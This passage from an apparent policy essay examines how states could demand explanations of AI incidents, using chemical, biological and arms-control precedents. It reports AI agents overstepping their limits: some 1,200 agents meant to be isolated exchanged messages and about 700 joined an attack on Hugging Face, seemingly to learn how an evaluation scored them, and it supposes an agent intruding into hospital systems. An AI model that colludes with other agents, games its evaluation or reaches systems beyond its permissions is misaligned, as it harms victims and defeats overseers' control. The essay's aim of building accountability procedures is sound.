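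Secrecy can also be a problem among the states demanding an explanation. At the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2026, Russia's representative complained that Western governments cite "classified data" and laboratory findings that they refuse to share on grounds of national security (Tarabrin (2026), in *Выступление постоянного представителя Российской Федерации при ОЗХО В.Е.Тарабрина на 111-й сессии*). If a state rejects an explanation because of secret evidence, it can't expect the requested state to rebut that evidence, and other governments have little reason to believe the rejection is justified.

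Counter-accusations are harder to handle because they can include legitimate questions. A may need the hospitals' network records, for example, to find the right agent among thousands. The simplest test of such a reply is to strike out everything about other states. If nothing remains, the reply is insufficient. A's questions should count as a separate request with its own deadline, so that A cannot withhold its answer until B has replied. B can prevent many of these questions by including the records A will need in its original request, provided they don't expose a source.

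A response is hardest to judge when the laboratory honestly says that it knows what its model did but cannot explain why. Engineers may be able to reconstruct every command an agent issued without knowing what in its training led it to issue them. Requiring an explanation of the model's inner workings would often ask for something the laboratory cannot provide, but accepting "the model behaved unexpectedly" as sufficient would excuse almost anything.

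A reasonable middle course is to require an explanation of the causes that people control. The laboratory can say what task it gave the agent, what access the agent had, which safeguard was missing or failed, and why nobody noticed earlier. It can also rerun the task under safe conditions and report how often the behaviour recurs. If the behaviour recurs in 3 runs out of 200 and nobody knows why, the answer should include that, along with what now limits the damage. The correction may then be to remove the agent's internet access, since the laboratory can't repair a fault it doesn't understand.

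An evasive laboratory could write much the same explanation as an honest one. To tell them apart, the asking states would need to see the test results or have someone outside the laboratory repeat the tests.

### What an AI explanation should contain

For an AI incident, A's answer to B, C and D should cover seven subjects:

- **System:** the model or agent, its version, who ran it and whether other copies are running.
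- **Permissions:** what the agent was allowed to do, which accounts and networks it could reach, and what it reached without permission.
- **Timeline:** when the activity started and stopped, when the laboratory first noticed it, and when A's government heard of it.
- **Affected parties:** the known victims in every country, and how the laboratory looked for others.
- **Containment:** who stopped the agent, how they confirmed that it had stopped, and whether any copy is unaccounted for.
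- **Cause:** the instructions, the failed safeguards and the human decisions that led to the incident.
- **Remaining doubt:** what A has not established, and what evidence would change its account.

These subjects should not all have the same deadline. B needs to know within a day or two whether the agent is still running, because its hospitals may have to disconnect their systems. A might need weeks to find the cause. An AI procedure could borrow the test-ban treaty's 48-hour deadline for answers about containment and the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day deadline for a first full account, then set a fixed date for the rest.

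The responding state should also be able to revise its account without penalty. If every correction counted as proof of an earlier lie, governments would say as little as possible in the first reply.

### The Hugging Face reports

The reports on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident are a useful model for the form of a response, although they came from a company and outside researchers, without a formal request from any government. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI published *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

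METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. States can't currently expect much more than this about the cause. METR gave numbers, based its explanation on the agents' behaviour, and used "seemed" to acknowledge doubt about their motives.

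The separate authorship is the most useful feature because the company can describe its systems and decisions while outsiders test the part of the account that depends on interpreting the agents' behaviour. A government could do the same by attaching an outside review to its answer.

Findings like METR's depend on records from OpenAI's systems of what the agents wrote and did. Outsiders can draw their own conclusions from these records, but it is much harder for them to tell whether OpenAI kept and handed over everything, or what its managers knew on a given day. On those points, they largely have to rely on what OpenAI says. The intrusion itself is easier to check, because Hugging Face had noticed it independently and could compare OpenAI's account with what it had seen on its own systems.

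A good report on one incident may also omit another. OpenAI already knew of the Medicare intrusion when the Hugging Face reports came out, but had not yet told Australia. Requesting states should therefore ask whether the laboratory knows of similar incidents elsewhere, even if they have evidence of only one.

OpenAI, with full access to its own records, took more than five weeks from identifying its agents to publishing its report. A government that must first get the records from a company will rarely produce a complete account in ten days.

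### Who decides

The asking state is best placed to judge whether an answer addresses what made it suspicious, but it may have made up its mind beforehand, as Britain had about Navalny, or have political reasons to keep the dispute going. Under Article IX, a state that asks through the Executive Council may call the reply inadequate and have the Council seek more information. To do so, the Council may ask the Director-General to set up a group of experts, who examine all the available data and report on the facts. If the state is still unsatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council. It can also request a special session of all the parties if the doubt remains after 60 days, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent.

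A council depends less on one government's opinion, and with a few dozen members it can meet quickly. But few of its members will be able to judge a technical answer themselves, which makes bloc voting more likely. Some negotiators of the test-ban treaty wanted a scientific advisory group to examine each clarification before the Council considered an inspection. Others feared that any such step would delay an inspection while the physical traces of an explosion faded.

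Most members at a meeting of all the parties will know little about the incident, so they will tend to judge the answer by how much they trust the states involved. Such a meeting is better suited to deciding whether a state has done its duty than to finding out what happened.

It would therefore make sense to let B, C and D each say that they remain unconvinced, without that alone putting A in breach. If they reject the answer, they should have to state in writing which question A has not answered or which evidence it has not addressed. Russia's assessment of 2 November 2021, though abusive, did this better than Britain's statement to the conference because it listed the questions Russia considered unanswered. A would then have a short period to fill the gaps before a council or meeting applied the tests and voted on whether A had fulfilled its duty. A and the states that asked should have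 no vote.

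## Procedures that work without a technical secretariat

An AI agreement may have no council to vote on an answer and no inspectors to check it. Governments have not created an AI organisation with the powers of the one in The Hague, so states that ask about an AI incident in the next few years will have to manage without one. Article V of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the Vienna Document's rules on unusual military activities already work without such an organisation, and governments have used both in serious disputes.

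A technical secretariat would receive the request, assess the answer, investigate if the answer is inadequate, and report its findings. The table shows who does each task with and without one.

| Task | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | Vienna Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | The Executive Council, which forwards it | A depositary: Russia, Britain or the United States | The requested state, with a copy to all the others |
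| Assess the answer | Experts chosen by the Director-General, then the Council | Each government for itself | Each government for itself, then a meeting |
| Investigate | The organisation's inspectors | Nobody, unless the UN Security Council or Secretary-General acts | Nobody, under this procedure |
| Report | The experts or inspectors | A meeting of the parties, by consensus | The two states, together or separately |

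Diplomats can easily receive a request and write most of a report, but they usually have no means of investigating.

### Article V and the consultative meeting

Under Article V of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the parties "undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems" with the convention's aims or application. Because this covers any problem, a state can raise one without alleging a breach. The wording comes partly from the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which also let parties verify one another's activities. Zanders (2023) points out in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* that the drafters of the biological convention left out the verification. He also cites a 1972 warning by Jozef Goldblat, an expert on arms control law, that such consultations would be unnecessary between friendly states and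 would not work between states at war.

The article mentions neither clarification nor a meeting. The parties added both at their review conferences, which take place about every five years. According to the UN Library Geneva, in 1980 they agreed that any party could call for a consultative meeting of experts, open to all. In 1986 they added a duty to cooperate with the meeting and a right to request specialised assistance through the United Nations. In 1991 they agreed that, within 30 days of a request, the depositaries would hold an informal meeting to settle the arrangements, and that the formal consultative meeting must open within 60 days.

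The parties have also said repeatedly that a state accused of a breach should give a specific and timely response, but they have set time limits only for the meetings, not for the response.

A formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no standing chair and no budget. UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists both as problems, along with the difficulty of finding a room in Geneva at short notice. Both times such a meeting was held, the parties avoided a dispute over the chair by choosing someone from the country that had presided over the previous review conference. The states that attend share the cost. The convention's implementation support unit, created in 2006, sends out the letters, and its chief served as secretary of the 2022 meeting. Only the meeting itself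 can make a finding, and it must do so by consensus, so both the accuser and the accused have to agree.

### Cuba's crop pest, 1997

Cuba made the first request. On 21 October 1996 an American anti-drugs plane crossed the island with Cuban permission. On 18 December officials in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. Eight days later Cuba asked Washington to explain smoke that had come from the plane. The United States answered on 2 February 1997 that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and used his smoke generator to mark his position. *Treaties are like roses* (The Trench, 2022), which Zanders wrote from the meeting's unpublished documents, reports this answer.

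Cuba did not accept this. It wrote to the UN Secretary-General, asked the UN's food agency for help against the infestation and took the matter to the UN Disarmament Commission. The US State Department called the accusation "deliberate disinformation". On 30 June Cuba asked Russia to convene a consultative meeting. Such a request had to go to one of the treaty's three depositaries, which included both Russia and the accused state, the United States.

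Some governments doubted that the convention covered insects, but they and the United States agreed to hear Cuba without settling that question. States that ask about an AI incident will need similar flexibility, since governments disagree about what counts as one.

The meeting opened on 25 August with 75 parties and three signatories present, according to *Cuba BW allegations*, a report by the research group VERTIC. Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to make their case, and then other delegations spoke. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already supplied the facts, and the meeting took no action on the request.

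Several delegations said they could not judge such a technical matter so quickly. The British chair, Ian Soutar, and six vice-chairs from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia therefore invited every party to send written observations within a month, including the views of its own experts. Twelve governments did so by Zanders's count and thirteen by UNIDIR's. Some saw no causal link between the plane and the insects. Others were unconvinced or could not reach a view in the time available. Cuba and the United States then commented on what the others had written.

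On 15 December Soutar reported to all the parties that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". He blamed the technical complexity of the subject and the time that had passed. It was clear by then that the plane had crossed Cuba and that part of the island had an infestation, and only the link between the two was in dispute.

Further tests might have helped. Genetic analysis could have shown whether the insects resembled those already present elsewhere in the Caribbean, and an examination of the plane's equipment could have shown whether it could release live insects or eggs. The Trench notes that the United States did not ask for the genetic analysis and that Cuba does not seem to have pressed for proof about the equipment. A technical secretariat could have proposed both tests, but at a meeting of diplomats the decision was left to two governments that each had reason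 to fear the result.

But the dispute died down. Cuba did not complain to the Security Council or ask the Secretary-General to investigate, although he has a mechanism for examining alleged uses of biological weapons. Zanders concludes that the meeting worked well for managing the conflict, even though it did not settle the facts.

### Russia's questions about laboratories in Ukraine

Russia invoked Article V in 2022 after almost four months of publicly claiming that the United States was funding military biological research in Ukrainian laboratories. It began making the claim in early March, shortly after invading Ukraine, and took it to the Security Council three times before the end of May.

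The direct exchange was much shorter. On 13 June Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States replied on the tenth day that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable", asked for legible copies and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving them. It also complained that the note contained assertions but no questions. Russia rejected the reply and, on 29 June, requested a formal meeting. Zanders finds no sign that Russia had consulted Ukraine.

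The parties kept to the timetable. According to UNODA (2022), the UN's disarmament office, the informal meeting took place on 27 July and the formal one opened on 26 August, two days before the deadline, with a brief procedural session. But the parties did not discuss the laboratories until 5 September, 68 days after the request. That would be far too late for hospitals waiting to hear whether an AI agent was still running.

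The meeting's final report lists 89 states parties as present, plus Syria, which had signed the convention but not ratified it. The sessions were private and had no summary records, but any state could have its papers published. More than 70 papers are available, whereas in 1997 the public got only a short report and, later, the chair's letter.

Russia questioned the United States and Ukraine about several matters:

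- **The choice of diseases.** In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022), Russia asked why American-supported laboratories studied anthrax and other highly dangerous infections when Ukraine's urgent problems were measles, polio, tuberculosis and HIV.
- **The movement of samples.** A 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry provided for sending dangerous strains to the United States on request. Russia asked why this was necessary.
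- **Secrecy.** The same agreement allowed the Pentagon to restrict the results. Russia asked in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) how this fitted with openness under the convention.
- **Means of delivery.** Russia cited an American patent of 2015 for an unmanned aircraft that would release infected mosquitoes, and a Turkish-made drone with equipment that it said could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol.

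According to *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Price, 2022), a State Department press statement, the American and Ukrainian experts explained that the laboratories worked on public health, biosafety and disease surveillance. The funding came from a programme that the United States set up in 1991 to secure weapons and expertise left over from the Soviet Union, and Russia itself had benefited from it for years. The convention encourages such cooperation for peaceful purposes.

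This is a reasonable answer to the question about diseases, because a programme meant to secure dangerous pathogens will deal more with anthrax than with measles. Russia also acknowledged in its own paper that tularaemia, another of the diseases it listed, occurs naturally throughout Ukraine and that several regions had seen sporadic cases of anthrax. The patent proves little, because an inventor can patent a device that nobody has built.

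Russia's question about secrecy was fairer, because a health agreement that lets a foreign defence ministry restrict research results needs some explanation, even if the reason is only to keep information about pathogens from thieves. But the work was less secret than Russia suggested. Zanders writes that many of the documents Russia presented as classified had been on public websites for years, including the website of the American embassy in Kyiv.

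### Positions after the meeting

The final report records that 42 parties made national statements, some of them on behalf of groups. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, a chapter of the 2023 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, went through the published statements and sorted the states into five groups:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| The United States and Ukraine had violated the convention | Russia alone |
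| Russia was entitled to consultations, and questions remained | 8: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe |
| The allegations were unfounded | 42 |
| Support for the convention and the procedure, but no view on the allegations | 12 |
| No public view | 25 |

The number of states that rejected the allegations also happens to be 42. Many of them endorsed the European Union's statement and did not speak themselves. Some states in the table did not attend. Zimbabwe, for example, co-sponsored Russia's closing statement but is not on the attendance list. Press reports gave the result as 35 states to 7, which Lentzos considers misleading because none of the seven said that anyone had broken the convention.

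Canada said it had compared "the nature and credibility" of what each side presented and found the American-supported work fully consistent with the convention (*Statement by Canada to Formal Article V Consultative Meeting*, Global Affairs Canada, 2022). China took Russia's side more firmly than most and added its own list of questions for the United States, but it did not endorse the accusation.

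Russia and seven other states in effect asked for an answer that removed all suspicion when they said in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022) that they had not received "exhaustive explanations that could completely allay the doubts".

There is also good reason to think that Russia had made up its mind beforehand. In *Right of Reply* (2022), Ward, who led the American delegation, says that Russia circulated a draft of the joint statement on the first day. Zanders reports the same, and Price adds that the United States and Ukraine had not yet begun their presentations. Zanders also writes that Russia kept raising new issues while the other two were answering the ones it had given notice of in advance. Russia, however, considered the answers inadequate, and its head of delegation said that the overwhelming majority of its claims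 had gone unanswered.

The meeting adopted its report by consensus, but the report says that there was no consensus on the outcome. It also says that the consultation fully conformed with the 1991 rules.

### The complaint to the Security Council

Article VI of the convention allows a state that "finds" another in breach to complain to the UN Security Council, with all possible evidence. All parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. Russia was the first state to use this article, on 24 October 2022. Its complaint ran to about 310 pages, most of which other governments had already seen.

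Russia also submitted a draft resolution to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would have investigated and reported by 30 November, two days into the convention's next review conference. The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The draft did not say who would chair it or how it would gather evidence. Mexico said it was unrealistic to expect a report in 28 days, and Norway objected that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint.

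On 2 November China and Russia voted for the draft, and the United States, Britain and France voted against it. The ten elected members abstained, so the draft received only two of the nine votes it needed. The elected members had agreed beforehand to abstain together to avoid showing divisions. Some rejected the allegations outright, while others did not want to set a precedent for how such investigations should work. Afterwards, several said that a state could not bring the Council the same evidence that had failed to persuade an earlier meeting.

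Whether a permanent member can veto such an investigation matters for AI because the United States and China are both permanent members. The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, also by Zanders, argues that the vote was procedural and therefore not open to a veto. The Council's president said the draft failed "to obtain the required number of votes" and did not mention a permanent member's opposition. That is weak evidence, because presidents use the same words for substantive drafts that get fewer than nine votes, such as the 2014 resolution on Palestinian statehood. The great powers also declared in 1945 that they could veto decisions to open an investigation. A government that complained to the Council about an American or Chinese laboratory should therefore expect a veto.

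The Council had no independent findings to consider. The UN's disarmament office repeatedly told the Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russia replied that the office relied on Ukraine's own declarations and could not verify them. Russia was right about that, however weak its case was. States submit these declarations under a voluntary system that began in the 1980s. The declarations do not go to any body that analyses them, and in 2022 only 99 of 184 parties sent one.

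### Forty-eight hours under the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document works much faster. A state worried about unusual and unscheduled activity by another state's forces outside their normal peacetime locations may ask that state for an explanation. It gives the cause of its concern and, as far as possible, the type and place of the activity. The other state should reply within 48 hours, and all participating states receive both the request and the reply.

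If the asking state is not satisfied, it may call a meeting with the other government within a further 48 hours. Either government may then call a meeting of all the participating states, also within 48 hours. Two permanent OSCE bodies jointly hold this second meeting and can recommend ways to calm the situation, but they decide by consensus, so the state under suspicion can block a recommendation. The OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre can provide a neutral place to meet, but it does not judge the answer. If each stage takes the full 48 hours and the next begins at once, the procedure takes six days, a tenth of the time that Article V allows before a meeting opens.

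Ukraine used the procedure in April 2021, when Russia was massing troops near its border and in occupied Crimea. Russia said the troops were exercising and threatened nobody, and it did not attend the meeting Ukraine called for 10 April. On 22 April Russia's defence minister declared the exercises over and ordered the troops back to their bases, but much of their equipment stayed behind. There is no evidence that Ukraine's request influenced the order.

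On 11 February 2022 Ukraine again asked Russia for an explanation, this time of a larger build-up. Two days later Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that Russia had not replied and called for a meeting within 48 hours. Russia attended neither that meeting nor the meeting of all participating states on 18 February. It invaded on 24 February, 13 days after the request.

The Vienna Document's deadlines were short enough that every stage was over before the invasion, but they were no use against a government that was preparing to attack and wanted to hide it. Russia's silence was still informative, because other governments could consider it alongside satellite photographs of the troops and the intelligence the United States was publishing about Russian plans. In an AI case, the requesting states would usually have much less evidence, and A's silence might mean guilt, confusion or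 that the laboratory had not answered A's letters.

The procedure also lets a state avoid explaining an activity by claiming that it is not unusual. A laboratory that lost control of an agent would be tempted to claim, similarly, that the incident was a routine test. An AI procedure could avoid this problem by requiring a state to answer whenever another state raises a concern, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

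The Vienna Document's provisions on hazardous military incidents may suit AI better. Some proposals for AI draw on the Document's measures. Each state names a contact point for such incidents. If one occurs, the state whose forces are involved should quickly explain it to the states it may affect, and they may ask for clarification. Because a request for clarification does not imply bad intentions, a government can admit a mistake more easily than if it were answering an accusation.

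### Whether the procedures failed

These procedures may have failed because nobody could rule on the facts. Both meetings under Article V ended without a conclusion, and Russia did not attend the meetings that Ukraine called. An inconclusive meeting can also help an accuser with a poor case. In August 2023 Russia told other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention that its questions were still pending because the meeting on them had reached no consensus, and that a state could start the procedure as often as it liked.

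The dispute also affected other business. *Diplomacy disrupted* (Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues, 2025) reports that delegations at the review conference that followed the Council's vote spent 185 minutes on Russia's allegations and related matters, about 5.5 per cent of the recorded time. That share is small, but the dispute also contributed to the loss of the conference's Final Declaration, in which the parties normally review how the convention is working. Russia wanted the text to say that its concerns were unresolved, while the United States, Ukraine and others wanted it to say only that a state had used Articles V and VI. The president eventually dropped the whole declaration.

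The other reading is that the meetings did what such meetings can do. They put the questions and answers on record, and the 2022 meeting left Russia almost isolated. Before that September, a government could avoid taking a position by saying it had not heard both sides. That was harder afterwards, and the Council members who asked for fresh evidence in November could point out that the meeting had already considered the old evidence. The 1997 meeting isolated no one, but it gave Cuba a hearing, and Cuba then let the matter rest.

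The second reading is more convincing for the 2022 case, but it depends on the claim having been weak. Counting how many governments accept a claim is a poor way to establish whether it is true. Many had rejected Russia's story in March, long before they saw the detailed answers, and Russia was unpopular because of the war. UNIDIR had warned in July that exchanging evidence might not sway governments that had already settled on a view.

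The same procedure could isolate the accuser if its claim is true but the accused state is persuasive. If the parties had met in 1988 about the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, a majority might well have accepted the Soviet story about tainted meat, and the United States, which was right to suspect the military, would have looked like a propagandist.

The written record matters more than the number of supporting states. It can't establish the truth at the time, but a specific false answer is easier to disprove later, when a witness comes forward or an archive opens. A government that knows this may prefer to say as little as possible, as Russia did in February 2022. The record helps most when other states have published specific questions, so that everyone can see which ones the government avoided.

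Zanders suggests deciding by a large majority instead of by consensus, so that neither the accuser nor the accused could block a result. He concedes that such a vote would still only collect opinions, not establish facts. It would at least end the procedure, which would have made it harder for Russia to claim in 2023 that its questions were still open. But it would make it easier for a bloc to declare a rival guilty without an investigation. A vote only on whether the requested state had answered each question would be less risky.

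### What B, C and D could take from these cases

If B, C and D had only an Article V procedure for AI, they could get a meeting with A in about two months, but A's government could deny everything and the meeting could end with a report that recorded no agreement. They would do much better with the Vienna Document's deadlines for the first reply and the first meeting, followed by a written round like the one in 1997 for the technical questions.

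UNIDIR thinks that round was one of the more useful features of the Cuban case. The one-month limit prevented delays, the two governments could respond to what others wrote, and vice-chairs from different regions made the process acceptable to more states. For an AI incident, governments with their own AI experts could submit observations on A's account of the logs, and governments without such experts could at least read several opinions. The weakness of 1997 would remain, however, if the experts could examine only what A chose to provide.

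Both Article V cases also show the value of settling the questions in advance. The states could agree that the meeting will consider only questions the requested state received in legible form, say, a week earlier. New questions would require a separate request. Under this rule, Russia could not have enlarged its case while the others were answering it, and the United States would have had no reason to complain about unreadable documents.

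Naming a neutral recipient for requests in advance would also help. Two of the biological convention's depositaries have been at the centre of its disputes. Cuba avoided the United States by writing to Russia, and Russia later wrote to Britain, which was not neutral about the war in Ukraine. An AI agreement could name the UN Secretary-General, as the Mine Ban Convention does, or a state without a large AI industry.

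### Talks on strengthening the biological convention

The lack of a body that could establish facts was already obvious in 1997. Soutar ended his letter by urging the parties to finish negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty that would have provided for verification. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and negotiations collapsed. Russia and China have often cited this since, including when they complained about the laboratories in Ukraine. More recently, American officials have said they are interested in resuming talks.

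The review conference ended in late 2022 without a Final Declaration, but it set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, including on compliance and verification. According to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, the conference also backed work on two new mechanisms, one of which would review developments in science and technology and advise the parties. Such advice could help diplomats understand a technical dispute, but it would not allow anyone to investigate it.

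The group aimed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. In December 2024 it nearly agreed on the two mechanisms but did not reach consensus. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI system for verification. As of early December 2026, none of this appears to have changed the consultation procedure. The limits are still 30 and 60 days, a finding still needs consensus, and the next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

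## Checking an answer when no neutral body can

At the two meetings on biological weapons, no one could test what the accused government said. A critic could conclude that such procedures are pointless without a neutral technical body. On this view, an answer is useful only if others can check it, and only a neutral body has the expertise, the access to evidence, and enough trust for governments to accept its findings.

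The conclusion follows if all of that is true. A Cold War dispute over a Soviet radar is a good test because the two governments had no neutral body to check the Soviet explanation, the explanation was false, and internal Soviet papers have since become public.

### A commission of two

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) limited defences against long-range missiles so that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could protect its whole territory and feel safe enough to strike first. Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two would consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". They would provide information "on a voluntary basis", so a side that asked a question had no right to an answer.

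Under its regulations, the Standing Consultative Commission had an American and a Soviet component, each led by a commissioner, and the commissioners took turns in the chair. Either could raise any matter within the Commission's competence, and they could write to each other between sessions. Each side brought its own experts and paid its own costs. The proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. The Commission had no staff, so the two governments did all the analysis. It also had no power to impose sanctions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out.

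People disagreed about how well this worked. An American commentary published with the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* states that in each case the United States raised, the Soviet activity stopped or further information eased the concern. The Carter administration said much the same in 1979. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under President Reagan, replied that Carter's officials had resolved their concerns by accepting violations. Both accounts could be accurate, since the side that raised a concern decides when it is resolved. The Commission mattered less after 1981. In *Arms Control Discourse*, Everard writes that the Reagan administration played down the Commission and that public accusations of cheating made the Commission's private talks harder.

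### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Construction had begun several years earlier, but cloud and long winter nights had delayed its discovery.

The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could also help direct missile defences. This one was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. However, the treaty allowed radars for tracking objects in space to be built anywhere and face any direction.

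*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes the exchange in the Commission, using a leaked secret American report. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet side to stop building the radar until the two sides had settled the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless". He said the radar would track objects in space, including manned Soviet spacecraft launched from Tyuratam and Plesetsk.

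That explanation was specific enough for outsiders to test. American analysts compared the radar's position and direction with the paths of Soviet spacecraft and concluded that it could not follow their launch, entry into orbit or landing. Ellis also told Starodubov that the radar resembled others the Soviet side had itself identified as early-warning radars, and that it filled an obvious gap in their coverage.

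Soviet officials knew of the problem. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. Katayev (1986) added that the Americans had received many explanations about space and were disputing them.

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three American congressmen, four congressional staff members and two scientists visit a radar site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports that they spent four hours there, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. They found a shoddy building at least two years from completion, without the reinforced walls they would expect in a missile-defence radar, and announced that it did not violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty "at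 this time".

Their observations may all have been correct, but the breach depended on the radar's purpose, location and direction. Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, told Congress that the visit had not changed the American assessment. He added that Mikhail Gorbachev had promised in October to stop construction for a year, but that the remaining work was indoors, so American intelligence could hardly tell whether it had stopped. *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* (Powell, 1988), a White House paper from the following July, mentions "some evidence" that construction had stopped.

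Meanwhile, six senior Soviet officials proposed a bargain in *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov and colleagues, 1987). The Soviet Union would halt work if the United States did the same at a radar in Britain and agreed to discuss its own radars. As a last resort, the Soviet Union would dismantle the equipment if neither side left the treaty for ten years.

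At a meeting of experts in Geneva in October 1988, the Soviet side gave six technical reasons why the radar could not provide early warning, recorded in the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1988). They said the radar lacked computers to process large amounts of data at once, protection against deliberate interference, a shelter against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, its own power supply, and a link for passing on warnings immediately. They also said it used signals typical of space tracking. Satellites could confirm little of this. But the Soviet expert weakened the explanation by adding that about three years of work would turn the radar into an early-warning radar.

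On 23 October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station had "directly and openly violated" the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that Moscow had already promised to dismantle it. The station had never gone into operation.

The Americans were right about the violation but may have exaggerated the danger. They suspected the radar was meant to direct a nationwide missile defence. Podvig (2002), in a history of Russia's early-warning system, traces the radar to a 1979 plan for more early-warning radars. Thomas Cochran, a physicist on the 1987 visit, later said its layout suited it only to early warning. He called it a violation but "not a threat", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*. A neutral body might have helped assess the danger, which required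 technical judgement more than photographs.

### How a false answer can be useful

Starodubov named a purpose and two launch sites, which gave American analysts details they could check by calculation. A flat denial would have given Ellis nothing to check. The Soviet government then had to defend Starodubov's account for six years, and every new explanation had to agree with the earlier ones, with the satellite photographs and with what Soviet engineers knew. A detailed false answer can therefore be useful even if nobody can refute it when it arrives, as long as somebody keeps a record of it.

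This is only a limited argument for asking. Six years is far too long to wait during an incident. The government that made the admission also wanted new arms agreements, which Washington was withholding over the radar. A government with no such interest might never have admitted it. Some false answers must also have gone unexposed, so the known cases make exposure look more common than it is.

Even an admission can mislead. Shevardnadze implied in his speech that the military had deceived the civilian leaders about the radar. But Katayev had written his note almost three years earlier, and Shevardnadze was one of the six who signed the 1987 proposals. He may still have learned the full story late, but his speech doesn't prove that he did.

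Privacy may also have made lying less risky. Moscow publicly claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but the details Starodubov gave in the Commission, and Ellis's rebuttal, reached the press through a leak. Private talks make it easier to correct a mistake without humiliation, so an AI procedure should probably keep answers confidential at first. If the requesting states later find that an answer was false, the procedure could let them publish it after giving the other state a chance to correct it.

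The treaty made the false answer easier to give. The American delegation wrote in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1988) that the two sides' failure in 1972 to agree on criteria for such radars had provided the Soviet "cover story". For AI, the obvious cover story is that an agent was taking part in an authorised test. Laboratories could make that claim checkable by recording, before each risky test, which outside systems the agent may contact. A government that later claimed the hospitals were part of a test would then have to produce a record that listed them.

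### Who could check instead

Krasnoyarsk shows that expertise and access can come from different places, and that access to the suspected site isn't always necessary. Even a neutral body may not be trusted by everyone. Russia refused to let the OPCW's secretariat work alone on the Navalny samples because it considered the secretariat biased. States without a secretariat have six main substitutes, each with its own gaps and likely critics.

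**Evidence held by the victims.** The hospitals' servers may have recorded each connection, the address it came from, the commands the agent ran and the files it opened. Investigators can use these records without A's permission, and nobody in A can delete them. But the records show only what happened on those machines, and an attacker may have forged the source address or used someone else's computer. A may also suspect the hospitals of altering their logs to hide poor security or to support a claim for damages.

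**National technical means.** Satellite photographs might show whether a data centre was operating, but intercepted traffic or messages could reveal much more, such as an agent contacting outside servers or engineers discussing how to stop it. Only a few governments can collect such material, and they rarely share it in full. A would object to the spying, and states outside the alliance would remember cases such as the *Yinhe*, where the intelligence was wrong.

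**Several states can pool their experts.** After the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in March 2010, killing 46 sailors, South Korea investigated with experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. They recovered parts of a torpedo and concluded that North Korea had fired it. North Korea denied this and asked to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused. China did not endorse the finding, and Russia sent its own team but published no report. In July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming an attacker.

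B, C and D could pool experts in the same way to examine their hospitals' machines. That would help most if one of them lacks specialists, and it would make a simple technical error less likely. The group could confirm how the agent got in and whether the three cases match, but it could not see the laboratory's records. A and its friends would distrust a group made up of the injured states and their allies, even if it included a country like Sweden. B might do better to invite an expert from A, although South Korea did not invite one from North Korea. If A's expert agreed that the logs were genuine, A would find it hard to dispute them later.

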